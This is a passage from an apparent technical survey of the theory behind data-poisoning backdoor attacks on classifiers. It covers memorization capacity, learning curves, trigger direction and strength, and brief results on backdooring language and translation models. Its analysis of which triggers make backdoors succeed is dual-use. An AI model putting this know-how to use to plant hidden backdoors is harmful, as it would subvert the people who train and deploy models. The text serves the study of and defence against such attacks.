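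More seriously, nobody could measure how easy a patch was to learn independently of whether the attack worked. When a different patch cut the success rate from 86% to 2% in Schwarzschild and colleagues' test, a supporter of this explanation could say that the second patch must have been harder to learn. If the rate had stayed at 86%, the same person could have said that both patches were easy. Without a way to measure difficulty beforehand, the explanation could not predict whether an attack with a new patch would work.

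**Memorisation** is the idea that the network stores the poisoned examples individually. If so, the backdoor should work on those pictures and close copies of them, but not on other pictures with the same trigger. This fits the attack in which Chen and colleagues used five noisy copies of one photograph, but not the usual patch attack, which works on pictures that were not in the training data.

The network might instead memorise the trigger itself, which would explain why moving or altering a trigger often stops it working. But according to *Backdoor Learning*, when defenders searched backdoored networks for the trigger, they usually recovered patterns that differed considerably from the original. The researchers who noticed this concluded that networks generalise from the trigger they were trained on. Manoj and Blum use "memorisation" differently, to mean a model's spare capacity to learn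 arbitrary labels on irrelevant inputs while staying correct on normal ones.

**Overfitting** occurs when a model fits accidental details of its training data that do not carry over to new data. An overfitted model is usually much less accurate on new examples than on its training set. A backdoored model does well on new clean examples and gives new triggered ones the attacker's label, so it has not overfitted in the ordinary sense. The four-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues also worked better when the training pictures were randomly flipped and cropped. This is a standard remedy for overfitting, so it should have weakened the backdoor if the backdoor depended on overfitting.

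The survey describes defences that prevent backdoors by mixing training pictures together or adding noise during training. These results don't help to choose between the three explanations. Mixing and noise make overfitting and memorisation harder, but they also disturb the trigger, so a supporter of any of the explanations could cite these results as evidence.

A weaker form of the overfitting explanation makes a clearer prediction. If a model needs some flexibility for its normal task and extra flexibility for the backdoor, limiting its flexibility should remove the backdoor before clean accuracy drops much.

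### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues tested this prediction. Their method brings in the poisoned examples gradually instead of comparing only a clean model with a poisoned one. For each value of β between 0 and 1, they look for the weights w that minimise

loss on clean examples + β × (loss on poisoned examples) + λ × (size of the weights)².

β sets how much the poisoned examples count in training, from not at all at β = 0 to fully at β = 1. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and a larger λ keeps the model simpler by penalising them more heavily. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β rises. A steep fall at the start means that the model learns the backdoor easily.

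For convex models, the researchers can calculate the slope at β = 0 from the clean model and the poisoned examples, without training on the poison. They can therefore make a prediction about an attack that nobody has carried out, provided they know the trigger. They rescaled the slope to lie between −1 and 1, where 0 means the model doesn't begin to learn the backdoor and values near 1 mean it learns the backdoor very quickly.

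Researchers trained four kinds of convex classifier on pairs of classes, such as sevens and ones or airplanes and frogs, with 1,500 training pictures for each pair. Each class had its own trigger, because a linear model can't connect the same trigger with two labels. The loss on triggered inputs fell faster with more poisoned examples, a larger or more visible trigger, or weaker regularisation. The loss on clean inputs hardly changed as long as the model was flexible enough.

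Some settings gave high accuracy on clean data while the backdoor failed, as the flexibility explanation predicts. For SVMs that allow curved boundaries, the best compromise combined strong regularisation with a setting that keeps the boundary smooth. The paper is less clear about linear classifiers, because one passage places the safe settings among weakly regularised models, which contradicts its general conclusion. A larger or more visible trigger left fewer safe settings, so a setting that stops one attack may not stop a stronger one.

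Cinà and colleagues also found that linear classifiers generally needed larger weights to learn the backdoor, and in the digit task the weights grew in the corner where the trigger was. One exception was telling fives from twos, where the clean model was already complex and did not become more so. They then looked up the seven training pictures that most influenced a given prediction. Many of these pictures carried the trigger in flexible models, but not in simpler ones.

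For deep networks, they retrained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of photographs. They treated a larger network and more passes through the training data as two ways of increasing complexity. The exact slope is unstable for deep networks, so they estimated it by comparing models trained at β = 0 and β = 0.01.

| Network | π, whole training set | Passes through the data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Estimated slope |
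|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% | 0.9986 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% | 0.9965 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% | 0.9992 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% | 0.9987 |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 94.4% | 98.3% | 0.9966 |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 95.1% | 98.9% | 0.9992 |

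The success rates partly agree with the prediction. With 5% poison, the larger network raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points and longer training raised it by about 10. With 15%, these increases shrank to about 6 points and 1 point. But none of the eight networks was safe, and the least vulnerable ones were also less accurate on clean pictures. ResNet-50 differs from ResNet-18 in more than size. Longer training also gives a network more updates on the poisoned examples, which could strengthen a backdoor whether or not the network becomes more complex.

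The slope worked well for convex models but was little use here. ResNet-18 had the same estimated slope, 0.9955, when the attack succeeded 41.6% of the time and when it succeeded 88.0%. Comparing β = 0 with β = 1 spread the estimates out slightly but still put some networks in the wrong order. ResNet-50 with 5% poison and 50 passes had a steeper slope than ResNet-18 with 15% poison and 10 passes, yet the attack on it succeeded less often. At β = 1 the network has already trained on the poisoned data at full weight, so one can test directly whether the attack works.

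## When is a backdoor possible at all?

Cinà and colleagues found that all eight networks they trained were vulnerable, but experiments like this can't show that every accurate model is. Manoj and Blum worked out mathematically when a backdoor is possible in classifiers with two classes. They showed that a family of models is open to attack if its models can label all clean data correctly and still give either label to triggered inputs, which never occur in the clean data. Otherwise, no attack can meet their definition of success.

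### Attacker, trigger and learner

In this framework, clean inputs come from a distribution D, and a true rule h* labels each input +1 or −1. The learner picks a classifier from a family H, such as all linear classifiers. H contains h*, so at least one classifier in the family labels every clean input correctly.

A trigger, which Manoj and Blum call a patch function, changes an input but not its true label. It can be easy to see. Adding a white square to the corner of a picture of a seven qualifies because the picture still shows a seven, whereas redrawing the seven as a zero does not. If a linear rule with weights w* determines the true labels, the additive trigger αv qualifies when v is perpendicular to w*, since it then leaves every score unchanged. It also qualifies when α is smaller than the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean input.

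The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker, who knows D, h* and the set of allowed triggers, picks a target label, a trigger and a number m.
2. The attacker draws m random inputs from the other class, applies the trigger and gives them all the target label.
3. The learner adds these to the clean examples and picks a classifier from H that makes the fewest errors on the combined set.

Finally, the learner runs empirical risk minimisation, with the share of errors as the loss. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must fit all the clean and poisoned examples without error. The classifier the learner chooses must also have an attack success rate of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker must fix m without knowing how many clean examples the learner will collect, and the attack must work for any number.

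### A backdoor in an unused dimension

Suppose each input has three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃. In the clean data, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1, x₂ can be anything, and x₃ is always 0. The true label is the sign of x₁. The target label is −1, and the trigger adds 1 to x₃.

| Input | Coordinates | Score with weights (1, 0, 0) | Score with weights (1, 0, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positive | (2, 5, 0) | 2 | 2 |
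| Clean negative | (−1, 5, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Triggered positive | (2, 5, 1) | 2 | −1 |

The weights (1, 0, −3) leave every clean label unchanged, because x₃ is 0 in all clean data. Every triggered positive input gets the score x₁ − 3, which is at most −1, so it is classified as negative. Any third weight below −2 would have the same effect. For a trigger of strength α, the third weight has to be below −2/α, so a trigger of strength 0.01 works just as well with a weight of −300.

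The learner cannot return the true rule (1, 0, 0), because that rule misclassifies every poisoned example while (1, 0, −3) misclassifies none. Any classifier the learner returns must fit all the poisoned examples. The remaining step is to show that such a classifier also gives the target label to new triggered inputs.

This step uses the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers in d dimensions it is d + 1, or d if the boundary has to pass through the origin. By a standard result of learning theory, a classifier that fits m random examples perfectly will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a share ε of new examples from the same source, as long as m is at least a constant times

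(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Manoj and Blum use the bound in this form. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, multiplies the VC dimension by log(1/ε), which is safer when the learner may pick any hypothesis that fits the training data perfectly.

Their first theorem on attacks, Theorem 3, extends the example from coordinates to features of any kind. The classifier computes a weighted sum of features, and the clean data use only some of them. The trigger must leave those features unchanged and make at least one of the others nonzero, always with the same sign. The proof gives the unused feature a weight large enough to outweigh the largest clean score. In the example, the third weight is −4.

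### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum then ask how much of this spare freedom a family of classifiers has. Take k sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that are not empty and do not overlap. The family H can memorize them on top of h* if, for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, it contains a classifier ĥ with

- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. The sets must have probability zero in the clean data, because otherwise one of the two labels for a set would cause errors on clean inputs. Manoj and Blum therefore call them irrelevant sets.

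In the example, the triggered positive inputs form such a set. The weights (1, 0, 0) label all of them positive, and the weights (1, 0, −3) label all of them negative. Both weight vectors classify every clean input correctly, so the capacity is at least one.

The number of sets that can be memorized is exactly one if the attacker may add any amount to x₃ but change nothing else. Take a clean positive input and two triggered versions of it, with different amounts added. The three points lie on a straight line, along which a linear classifier can change its label at most once. The clean point has to stay positive, so if it lies between the two triggered points, they can't both be negative. If it lies at one end, the nearer triggered point can't be negative while the farther one is positive. In either case the classifier can't produce every combination of labels for the triggered points, so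 no two sets can both be memorized.

In general, the capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, because a family that can label k sets in every combination can do the same with one point from each set.

### One spare set is enough for an attack

For backdoors, capacity is measured over the sets an attacker can reach. Each allowed trigger gives one such set, which contains the triggered versions of all inputs outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove in Theorem 9 that a capacity of at least one over these sets is enough for a successful attack.

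The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. If H can memorize the set of triggered inputs, it contains a classifier that gives them all the target label and agrees with h* on clean data. This classifier fits the combined training set perfectly, so the learner will choose it or another perfect fit. Either way, the chosen classifier gives all m poisoned examples the attacker's labels, and the standard bound then applies to new triggered inputs. If the capacity is k, the attacker can install k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

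The bound on m does not depend on the number of clean examples. Clean data do not contradict the poisoned data, so adding more does not weaken the attack, and it can keep working as the poison fraction π shrinks towards zero. Souly and colleagues' near-constant number of poisoned documents looks similar, although they also varied the size of the model, and the VC dimension usually grows with model size.

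Theorem 10 states the converse, that no attack can meet the definition if the capacity for the reachable sets is zero. The proof starts by assuming that such an attack exists and considers how often its triggered inputs occur in clean data.

If the triggered inputs occur with positive probability, the learner's classifier gives nearly all of them the target label, although their true label is the other one. More clean examples cannot reduce the resulting error on clean data, which contradicts the low clean error that the attacker also wants. If the triggered inputs occur with probability zero, they form an irrelevant set. The true rule gives this set one label and the backdoored classifier gives it the other, so H can memorize it, which contradicts the assumption that the capacity is zero.

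Peinemann and colleagues cite the result only for the claim that spare capacity is necessary for a backdoor. Within the framework, spare capacity is also sufficient.

### Which problems have spare capacity?

The three-dimensional example generalizes. If linear classifiers work in d dimensions but the clean data occupy only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s, because each unused direction can carry its own trigger. In pictures of digits, a corner pixel that is black in every clean picture is an unused direction. A linear rule that separates two digits perfectly can therefore have a backdoor triggered by changing that pixel.

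The attacker doesn't need to know which directions the data leave unused. Suppose the data occupy 100 of 10,000 dimensions, and the attacker picks a trigger of length 1 in a random direction. On average, 1% of its squared length lies within the data's dimensions, so adding it moves an input by about √0.01 = 0.1 within those dimensions and about 0.995 outside them. If the margin is larger than 0.1, the true label stays the same, and the component outside the data's dimensions acts as the trigger. Manoj and Blum prove in Theorem 5 that this works with high probability if d is at least a constant times s log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin. Manoj's doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), lowered the requirement to (s + log(1/δ))/γ².

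Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers have zero capacity when their decision boundary passes through the origin and the clean data fill a convex region. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Their proof uses straight lines again. A linear classifier that is right on almost all positive inputs must also be right on every point surrounded by them, so only points on the outer surface of the positive part could have the wrong label. Suppose one does. A line from that point to a negative input well inside the region passes through correctly labeled positive points, but the classifier labels both ends negative. The label would have to change twice along the line, and a linear classifier's label can change at most once.

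More flexible families can be backdoored even when inputs cover the whole input space. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch between the two labels at most d times along the interval. It can flip the label of a single point by switching just before it and back just after, which uses two switches. If the true rule switches s times, the capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With s = 1 and d = 5, the classifier can flip two points. A single number has probability zero, so these flips don't reduce clean accuracy. The trigger has to replace the whole input with one exact number, so it is more like the single photograph of Chen and colleagues than a sticker.

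### Limiting the size of the weights

So far the learner could use weights of any size, so a trigger of strength 0.01 worked as well as one of strength 1. Theorem 6 covers a learner who knows that the clean classes are separable with margin γ. This learner accepts only weights w of length at most 1/γ that give every training example a score with the right sign and a size of at least 1. Such weights exist for clean data. Manoj and Blum prove that none exist for a training set with enough poisoned examples, provided the trigger has length at most γ.

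To fit a positive input and its triggered version, the score has to drop from at least 1 to at most −1. A trigger of length γ can change a score by at most γ times the length of w, which is at most 1 here, while the drop has to be at least 2. (The full proof adds a sampling argument, because the clean originals of the poisoned examples may not be in the training set.)

In the three-dimensional example γ is 1, so the weights can have length at most 1. The shortest weights that satisfy the requirements for both clean and triggered inputs are (1, 0, −3), with length √10 ≈ 3.2, which exceeds this limit. If the learner allowed a length of 2, the attack would need a trigger strength of at least √3 ≈ 1.7. Trigger strength therefore matters again when the weights are limited, which is consistent with what Cinà and colleagues saw when they penalised large weights.

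The theorem shows only that some training examples will not fit. The learner could still learn a backdoored classifier that makes a few errors. The misfit is a useful warning only if we are confident that clean data would have fitted perfectly, which is rare with real data. Manoj and Blum also prove results about detecting and filtering poisoned examples, under further assumptions.

### Noisy labels and nearly unused dimensions

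The framework assumes that every label is correct, but real labels contain mistakes. An attack through an unused dimension can still work despite them. Suppose the best linear classifier gets 300 unpoisoned examples wrong because of noisy labels. The learner can keep that classifier's weights and add a large weight on the unused dimension, which fits all the poisoned examples without changing the 300 errors. No linear classifier makes fewer than 300 errors on the unpoisoned examples, so one with the fewest errors overall must fit every poisoned example.

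A dimension that is almost unused is a bigger problem for the criterion. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example x₁ is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, and x₃ is uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01 instead of fixed at 0. The true boundary passes through the origin. A linear rule now labels all clean data correctly only if its boundary is exactly the true one, in which case it also labels triggered inputs correctly, so the capacity falls from one to zero.

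The weights (1, 0, −3) nevertheless make a very good backdoor. They still classify every triggered positive input as negative, and they misclassify only about 0.4% of clean inputs, all close to the boundary. If 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, the true rule gets those 100 wrong, while the backdoored rule gets about 37 clean ones wrong, so minimising training errors favours the backdoored rule.

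This doesn't contradict Theorem 10, because the attack fails once there is enough clean data. With a million clean examples and the same 100 poisoned ones, the backdoored rule makes about 3,750 errors and the true rule still makes 100. For these weights to make fewer errors than the true rule, the attacker now has to poison a little under 0.4% of the training set, rather than a fixed number of examples.

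A capacity of zero therefore rules out a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy unchanged and survives any amount of clean data, but not one that reduces clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which a customer might never notice. Sensor noise alone makes most pixels vary a little, so for linear classifiers on photographs the nearly unused dimension is probably the more realistic case.

The framework also assumes only two classes. The idea carries over to more classes, because a model that can give a spare set any of ten labels can also give it the attacker's label, but the bounds would need a replacement for the VC dimension. The framework covers only dirty-label attacks, so it doesn't apply to the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

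### Networks that can fit almost anything

Large networks can fit almost any labels on their training data, so they can usually keep the clean labels and give either label to triggered inputs, as long as these look different from clean ones. Under the criterion, a backdoor is therefore nearly always possible in such networks. This agrees with the experiments but doesn't distinguish one attack from another. The criterion can't explain why one small patch worked and another failed in Schwarzschild and colleagues' test, because the network presumably had the capacity for both. It also can't settle Wang and colleagues' questions about trigger direction and strength, because it only determines whether a backdoor is possible.

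The bound on m also becomes useless. With ε = δ = 0.05 and the unknown constant set to 1, the bound for linear classifiers on pictures of 28 × 28 pixels, which have a VC dimension of 785, is about 15,800 poisoned pictures. Khan and Abusaqer's attack on logistic regression worked with about 400. Even if ResNet-18's VC dimension were only as large as its number of weights, about 11 million, the bound would be about 220 million poisoned pictures, while researchers usually train the network on 50,000. Kaneko likewise calls a VC-based bound loose at the scale of current language models.

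More seriously, the proof has a gap when the family is this flexible. A network could memorise each poisoned example separately and then ignore the trigger on new inputs. This network and one with a working backdoor both have zero training error, so empirical risk minimisation doesn't favour either, and the VC bound rules out the memorising network only when m is enormous. In a footnote about detecting backdoors in deep networks, Manoj and Blum warn that their result does not automatically apply there, because VC arguments don't explain why these networks do well on new data. To explain why networks usually learn the trigger, a theory has to describe how training selects one of the many networks that fit the data perfectly.

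Training can also fail to install a backdoor even when the network has room for it. Manoj and Blum's learner always finds a classifier with the fewest errors, however long the search takes. Kaneko considers learners with realistic computing time and triggers that follow a rule, such as a hidden pattern that depends on a secret key. If the attacker can convey the rule only through the labels of poisoned examples, then a training procedure that installs the backdoor has in effect learned the rule from examples, because one can recognise triggers by checking whether they activate the trained model's backdoor. So no efficient training procedure can install a rule that is too hard to learn efficiently, even in a network large enough to compute it.

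Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form but with different secret keys. The attack succeeded when the key was a single position in the input. When the key was fully random, which made the rule as hard to learn as a standard problem in cryptography, the success rate stayed at chance.

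## Which trigger works best, and is a stronger one always better?

Two groups have compared triggers mathematically, by direction and by strength. Both found that a trigger works best in a direction along which clean data hardly vary. They seem to disagree about strength. Wang and colleagues concluded that a stronger trigger makes a better attack, while Flynn and colleagues found that strengthening the trigger beyond a certain point makes the attack worse.

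### Distance from the clean data

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks through the Adaptability Hypothesis*, started from kernel-based models, which predict a label for a new input mainly from the training examples near it. Their adaptability hypothesis is that in an effective attack, adding the poisoned examples hardly changes the model's predictions on original data far from them. They report that experiments with image datasets and recent attacks support this.

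A small calculation shows why distance helps. Kernel smoothing, a simple model of this kind, averages the training labels, weighting each by a function of its example's distance d from the input, such as exp(−d²/2). Suppose 40 clean source examples lie at (−3, 0) and 10 poisoned ones, labelled "target", lie at (−3, α). The model predicts "target" wherever that label has more than half the total weight.

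| Trigger strength α | Weight of "target" for a clean source input | Weight of "target" for a triggered one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 3% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.008% | 99.9% |

At strength 1, the 40 clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones even at the triggered point, so the backdoor fails, and the poison still disturbs predictions on clean inputs. At strength 4, each group barely affects predictions for the other. Here, greater distance between the groups helps the attacker both make the backdoor work and preserve predictions on clean inputs.

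The hypothesis doesn't specify how much distance is enough. The same seven researchers took up that question in the paper by Wang and colleagues.

### Bounds on the loss

In Wang and colleagues' model, the attacker picks each training example with probability π, adds αv to it and labels it "target", whatever its class. The learner estimates the probability of each label, and the loss measures how far the estimate is from the correct probability. In symbols, their definition of success is

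max(loss on clean inputs, loss on triggered inputs) ≲ loss of a clean model on clean inputs,

where ≲ means "at most a constant times, as n grows".

Two quantities determine the upper bounds. One is r, the poisoned model's loss on new data from the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples that it trained on. The other is T, the probability that a clean input lies more than α/4 from the centre of its class, measured along v. (If the classes differ, T is the larger value.) For squared error, the bounds are

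- loss on clean inputs ≤ (r + c·T) / (1 − π)
- loss on triggered inputs ≤ (r + c·T) / π

with a constant c. For many learning methods r shrinks to zero as the training set grows. T does not, because it depends only on the trigger and the clean data. It reflects the overlap between triggered and clean inputs, where the same input can carry either label and more data can't settle which is right.

The lower bounds use D, the lowest density of clean source inputs in a small region at the trigger's distance from the centre of their class. For squared error they are

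- loss on clean inputs ≥ c₁π²D² − c₂√r
- loss on triggered inputs ≥ c₁(1 − π)²D² − c₂√r.

If the trigger moves inputs to where clean inputs are common, D is large and no learner can avoid some loss. Wang and colleagues assume that the density of each class falls steadily in every direction away from its centre, as in a bell-shaped distribution. Under this assumption, a stronger trigger lowers both T and D, which lowers all four bounds.

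The guarantee for triggered inputs weakens when the poison fraction π is small, and the guarantee for clean inputs weakens when π is near 1. Wang and colleagues saw both effects on MNIST with a faint 2 × 2 patch. At π = 0.1%, the network gave the attacker's label to 41% of triggered pictures, and at π = 1% it did so for 92%. Clean accuracy was still 98% when half the training set was poisoned, and fell to 42% only at π = 99%.

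### The direction with the least variance

For a fixed strength, the best trigger direction is the one in which T and D fall fastest. If both classes are Gaussian with covariance Σ, that is the direction of smallest variance.

In the two-dimensional example, where the variance is 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically, a trigger of strength α = 8 gives α/4 = 2. Only 0.5% of clean points lie more than 2 from their centre vertically, but 25% do horizontally.

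Wang and colleagues state that this direction minimises the loss. Their proof shows something slightly weaker, that it minimises the upper and lower bounds on the loss. Since these bounds don't meet, another direction could in principle give a lower loss.

In photographs, low-variance directions tend to be fine patterns, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The direction that brightens both has variance 1.9, while the direction that brightens one and darkens the other has variance 0.1. This might be why Pang and colleagues got a higher success rate after scattering the pixels of a solid patch. Distant pixels are less correlated, so the scattered pattern would have a lower variance. It might also help explain why two patches of the same size performed so differently in Schwarzschild and colleagues'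 test. Neither group measured the variances, though this can be done with a sample of clean pictures before running an attack.

### Why the required strength grows with the data

Wang and colleagues also asked how strong the trigger must be. Suppose a clean model's loss shrinks like n^(−γ), where γ depends on the learning method and the data, and let s² be the variance along v. For Gaussian data, T shrinks roughly like exp(−α²/(32s²)). The attack succeeds if this falls at least as fast as the clean model's loss, which means

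α² ≥ 32·s²·γ·ln n.

The attack provably fails if α² stays below some smaller multiple of ln n. Because success is defined only for growing n, the growth rate is more informative than the exact constants. Increasing n from 10,000 examples to 100 million doubles ln n, so the required strength rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

The word "fails" is misleading here, because an attack can fail by this definition even if 97% of triggered inputs get the target label at every n. A trigger of fixed strength leaves a fixed overlap with the clean data, so the loss on triggered inputs levels off while a clean model's loss keeps shrinking.

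T and D are both zero if the clean data don't vary at all along v. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any strength above zero then succeeds. Manoj and Blum's unused dimension is the same case, but they reached it by analyzing capacity rather than statistics.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the learner's loss on the poisoned mixture shrinks as fast as a clean model's loss on clean data. With a very weak trigger, meeting that assumption can take an enormous amount of data. In the kernel example, a trigger of strength 0.01 leaves the poisoned examples very close to the clean ones. The average at a triggered point then includes 40 "source" labels and 10 "target" labels, so the backdoor fails. It would work only if the model gave weight only to much closer examples, which requires far more data. The claim that a trigger of any strength works therefore holds as the amount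 of data grows without bound, but a given training set still has a minimum strength.

Wang and colleagues offer this result as an explanation for invisible triggers, citing the attack by Li and colleagues. The result applies only loosely to that attack, because the theorem covers one fixed trigger and the attack gives every picture its own noise pattern.

They prove the same result for generative models, which output text or pictures instead of labels. A word or class number that never occurs in clean inputs can act as the unused direction. They trained a translation model to produce a chosen word whenever the input contained "Brunson". It did so more than 96% of the time, and its score on a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%. The experiment shows that such an attack can work, but it doesn't test the claim about arbitrarily small strengths, because a word is either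 present or absent.

### Simulated points and real pictures

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on the two Gaussian clouds from the earlier example, with n = 100 and π = 0.2. They used kernel smoothing, tried trigger strengths of 1, 3 and 5 in five directions, and repeated each test 20 times. Errors on both clean and triggered inputs fell as the trigger got stronger. The trigger's direction made a large difference to errors on triggered inputs and a smaller difference to errors on clean ones. Triggered inputs had the fewest errors when the trigger was vertical.

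Like the earlier example, the simulation can't separate the effect of low variance from the effect of being perpendicular to the class difference. The upper bounds also don't cover every simulated case, because they require α to be at least four times the distance, along v, from the target centre to the source centre. For a trigger pointing straight from target to source, that means a strength of at least 24.

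For a test on pictures, the researchers put a square patch in the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training set, 2 × 2 pixels on MNIST and 3 × 3 on CIFAR-10, and varied its brightness. These are their results for a ResNet:

| Pixel value, out of 255 | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, accuracy on triggered inputs | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
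| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Accuracy on triggered inputs is the share that get the attacker's label. On MNIST the results agree well with the theory. The corner is normally black, so the pixel value is a direct measure of the trigger's strength, from about 0.008 in the top row to 0.24 in the bottom one. Clean accuracy improves along with the attack, as the bounds suggest. The 82% in the top row is surprisingly low, however, because even a network that ignored the trigger would have been trained on only 5% wrong labels.

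The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker evidence. The patch replaces the original pixels, and the corners of photographs are usually not black. Patches with values 1 and 30 are both very dark, and on a bright picture the patch with value 1 makes the larger change. The brighter patch evidently worked better, but it isn't clear that it was the stronger trigger in the theorem's sense.

Wang and colleagues also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much each changes each dimension of the data, relative to that dimension's standard deviation. The warping attack WaNet and two attacks from *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made larger relative changes in the low-variance dimensions than the plain patch of Gu and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theory. But dividing by the standard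 deviation makes the same change look larger in low-variance dimensions, and the plain patch already works very well on CIFAR-10.

### How a training trigger can be too strong

An attacker often has less freedom at test time than during training. For example, a sticker on a stop sign is limited in size, but the attacker can edit the training pictures at will. Flynn and colleagues therefore fixed the strength of the test trigger and varied only the training trigger.

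Flynn and colleagues studied linear classifiers with a penalty λ on large weights, trained on two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ. They let the numbers of coordinates and training examples grow together at a fixed ratio, which is closer to practice than the usual assumption in earlier analyses that examples far outnumber coordinates. Their image experiments had 3,072 pixel values per picture and about 9,600 training pictures, a ratio of 0.32.

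The quantity to watch is w · v, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger direction. It can be called the trigger's imprint, since a test trigger raises an input's score by its strength times w · v. For squared loss, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, the average imprint is

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²).

It rises at first, peaks at α² = B/C, and then falls towards zero. If v and μ both lie along axes of the clouds, with variances s_v² and s_μ², the constants are

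- A = πb(1 + 2(1 − π)a)
- B = 1 + a
- C = πb(1 + (1 − π)a)

where a = τ‖μ‖²/(λ + τs_μ²) and b = τ/(λ + τs_v²). The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and adjusts for the limited amount of data. It doesn't depend on the trigger.

If π = 5% and a = b = 1, then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, and the peak is at α ≈ 4.5. The third column below gives w · μ, the weight on the real difference between the classes, from a similar formula in the same paper. A typical source input has a score of −(w · μ), so a test trigger changes its label only if the trigger's strength times the imprint exceeds w · μ. The last column gives the strength needed.

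| Training strength α | Imprint w · v | Class weight w · μ | Test strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.468 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | 6.9 |

Training with a trigger of strength 20 leaves about the same imprint as training with one of strength 1. An attacker limited to a test trigger of strength 4 would succeed on a typical source input only in the middle row.

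The two weak imprints have different causes. At strength 1, the poisoned examples lie close to the clean source examples but have the opposite label. Fitting them would require a large weight on v, which would increase the penalty and make the scores of clean inputs noisier. Because they are only 5% of the data, the classifier mostly fails to fit them.

At strength 20 the classifier can fit the poisoned examples with a small weight. It has to raise their average score by roughly 1.4, and the trigger is so long that a weight of 0.07 is enough. Training doesn't increase the weight further, so the classifier responds weakly to a shorter trigger at test time. The formula shows the same effect, since a least-squares weight is roughly the covariance between position and label divided by the variance of position. The poisoned examples add to the covariance in proportion to α and to the variance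 in proportion to α².

Most classifiers use another loss, such as the logistic loss, which is nearly flat for examples the model already gets right by a wide margin. Very strong triggers put the poisoned examples in that flat region, where they hardly influence the weights. Flynn and colleagues prove that the imprint again peaks at a finite trigger strength α, and that for logistic loss it then falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. With unlimited data, as the trigger gets stronger, the classifier approaches the one it would have learned without the poisoned examples.

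The best training strength α scales roughly as 1/√π, where π is the poison fraction. In the worked case, lowering π from 5% to 1% raises the best α from 4.5 to 10 and reduces the peak imprint from 0.164 to 0.075. More poison doesn't help much once the training trigger is very strong. At α = 20, the imprint stays at 0.071 when π rises from 5% to 20%.

### Variance without the confusion

The formula also separates the two properties that Wang and colleagues' simulation mixed together. The direction v enters the formula only through b, which is largest where the clean data vary least. A larger b gives a larger imprint at every trigger strength. Flynn and colleagues checked this with 300 coordinates, 5,000 examples and π = 20%. They changed only the variance along the trigger, which they kept perpendicular to the class difference.

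With the paper's settings, the formula gives a peak imprint of about 0.32 at a training strength of 2.0 when the variance is 0.2, and about 0.18 at a strength of 3.5 when the variance is 1.8. The weights of trained classifiers agreed with the theory at a fixed strength of 4. So low variance helps by itself, at least in a linear model.

The advantage shrinks as the training trigger gets stronger, because b appears in both A and C and eventually cancels. An attacker who trains with a very strong trigger therefore gains little from choosing its direction carefully.

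A direction with no variance is also less special here than in Wang and colleagues' theorem. The penalty λ keeps b finite, so an extremely weak trigger leaves almost no imprint. In the worked case with b = 1, a trigger used at equal strength in training and testing has to exceed about 3.0 to change the label of a typical source input. With no variance along v and λ = 0.0001, b is about 10,000 and the minimum drops to about 0.03. That is small enough to be invisible in a picture, but it isn't zero. (Seddik and Seddik's budget curve plots such minimum strengths against the poison fraction.)

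### Why clean accuracy rises

In the table of imprints, w · μ, the weight on the real difference between the classes, rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. Weakly triggered examples sit among the clean source examples but have the wrong label, which lowers this weight. As the trigger gets stronger, the poisoned examples move away from the clean ones and the weight recovers.

A larger weight doesn't automatically mean better accuracy. The clean accuracy of a linear classifier on this data is

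Φ( w · μ / √(variance of the score) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If w pointed exactly along the best direction, making it longer would increase the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, and accuracy would stay the same. This is what happens with unlimited data once the imprint is negligible.

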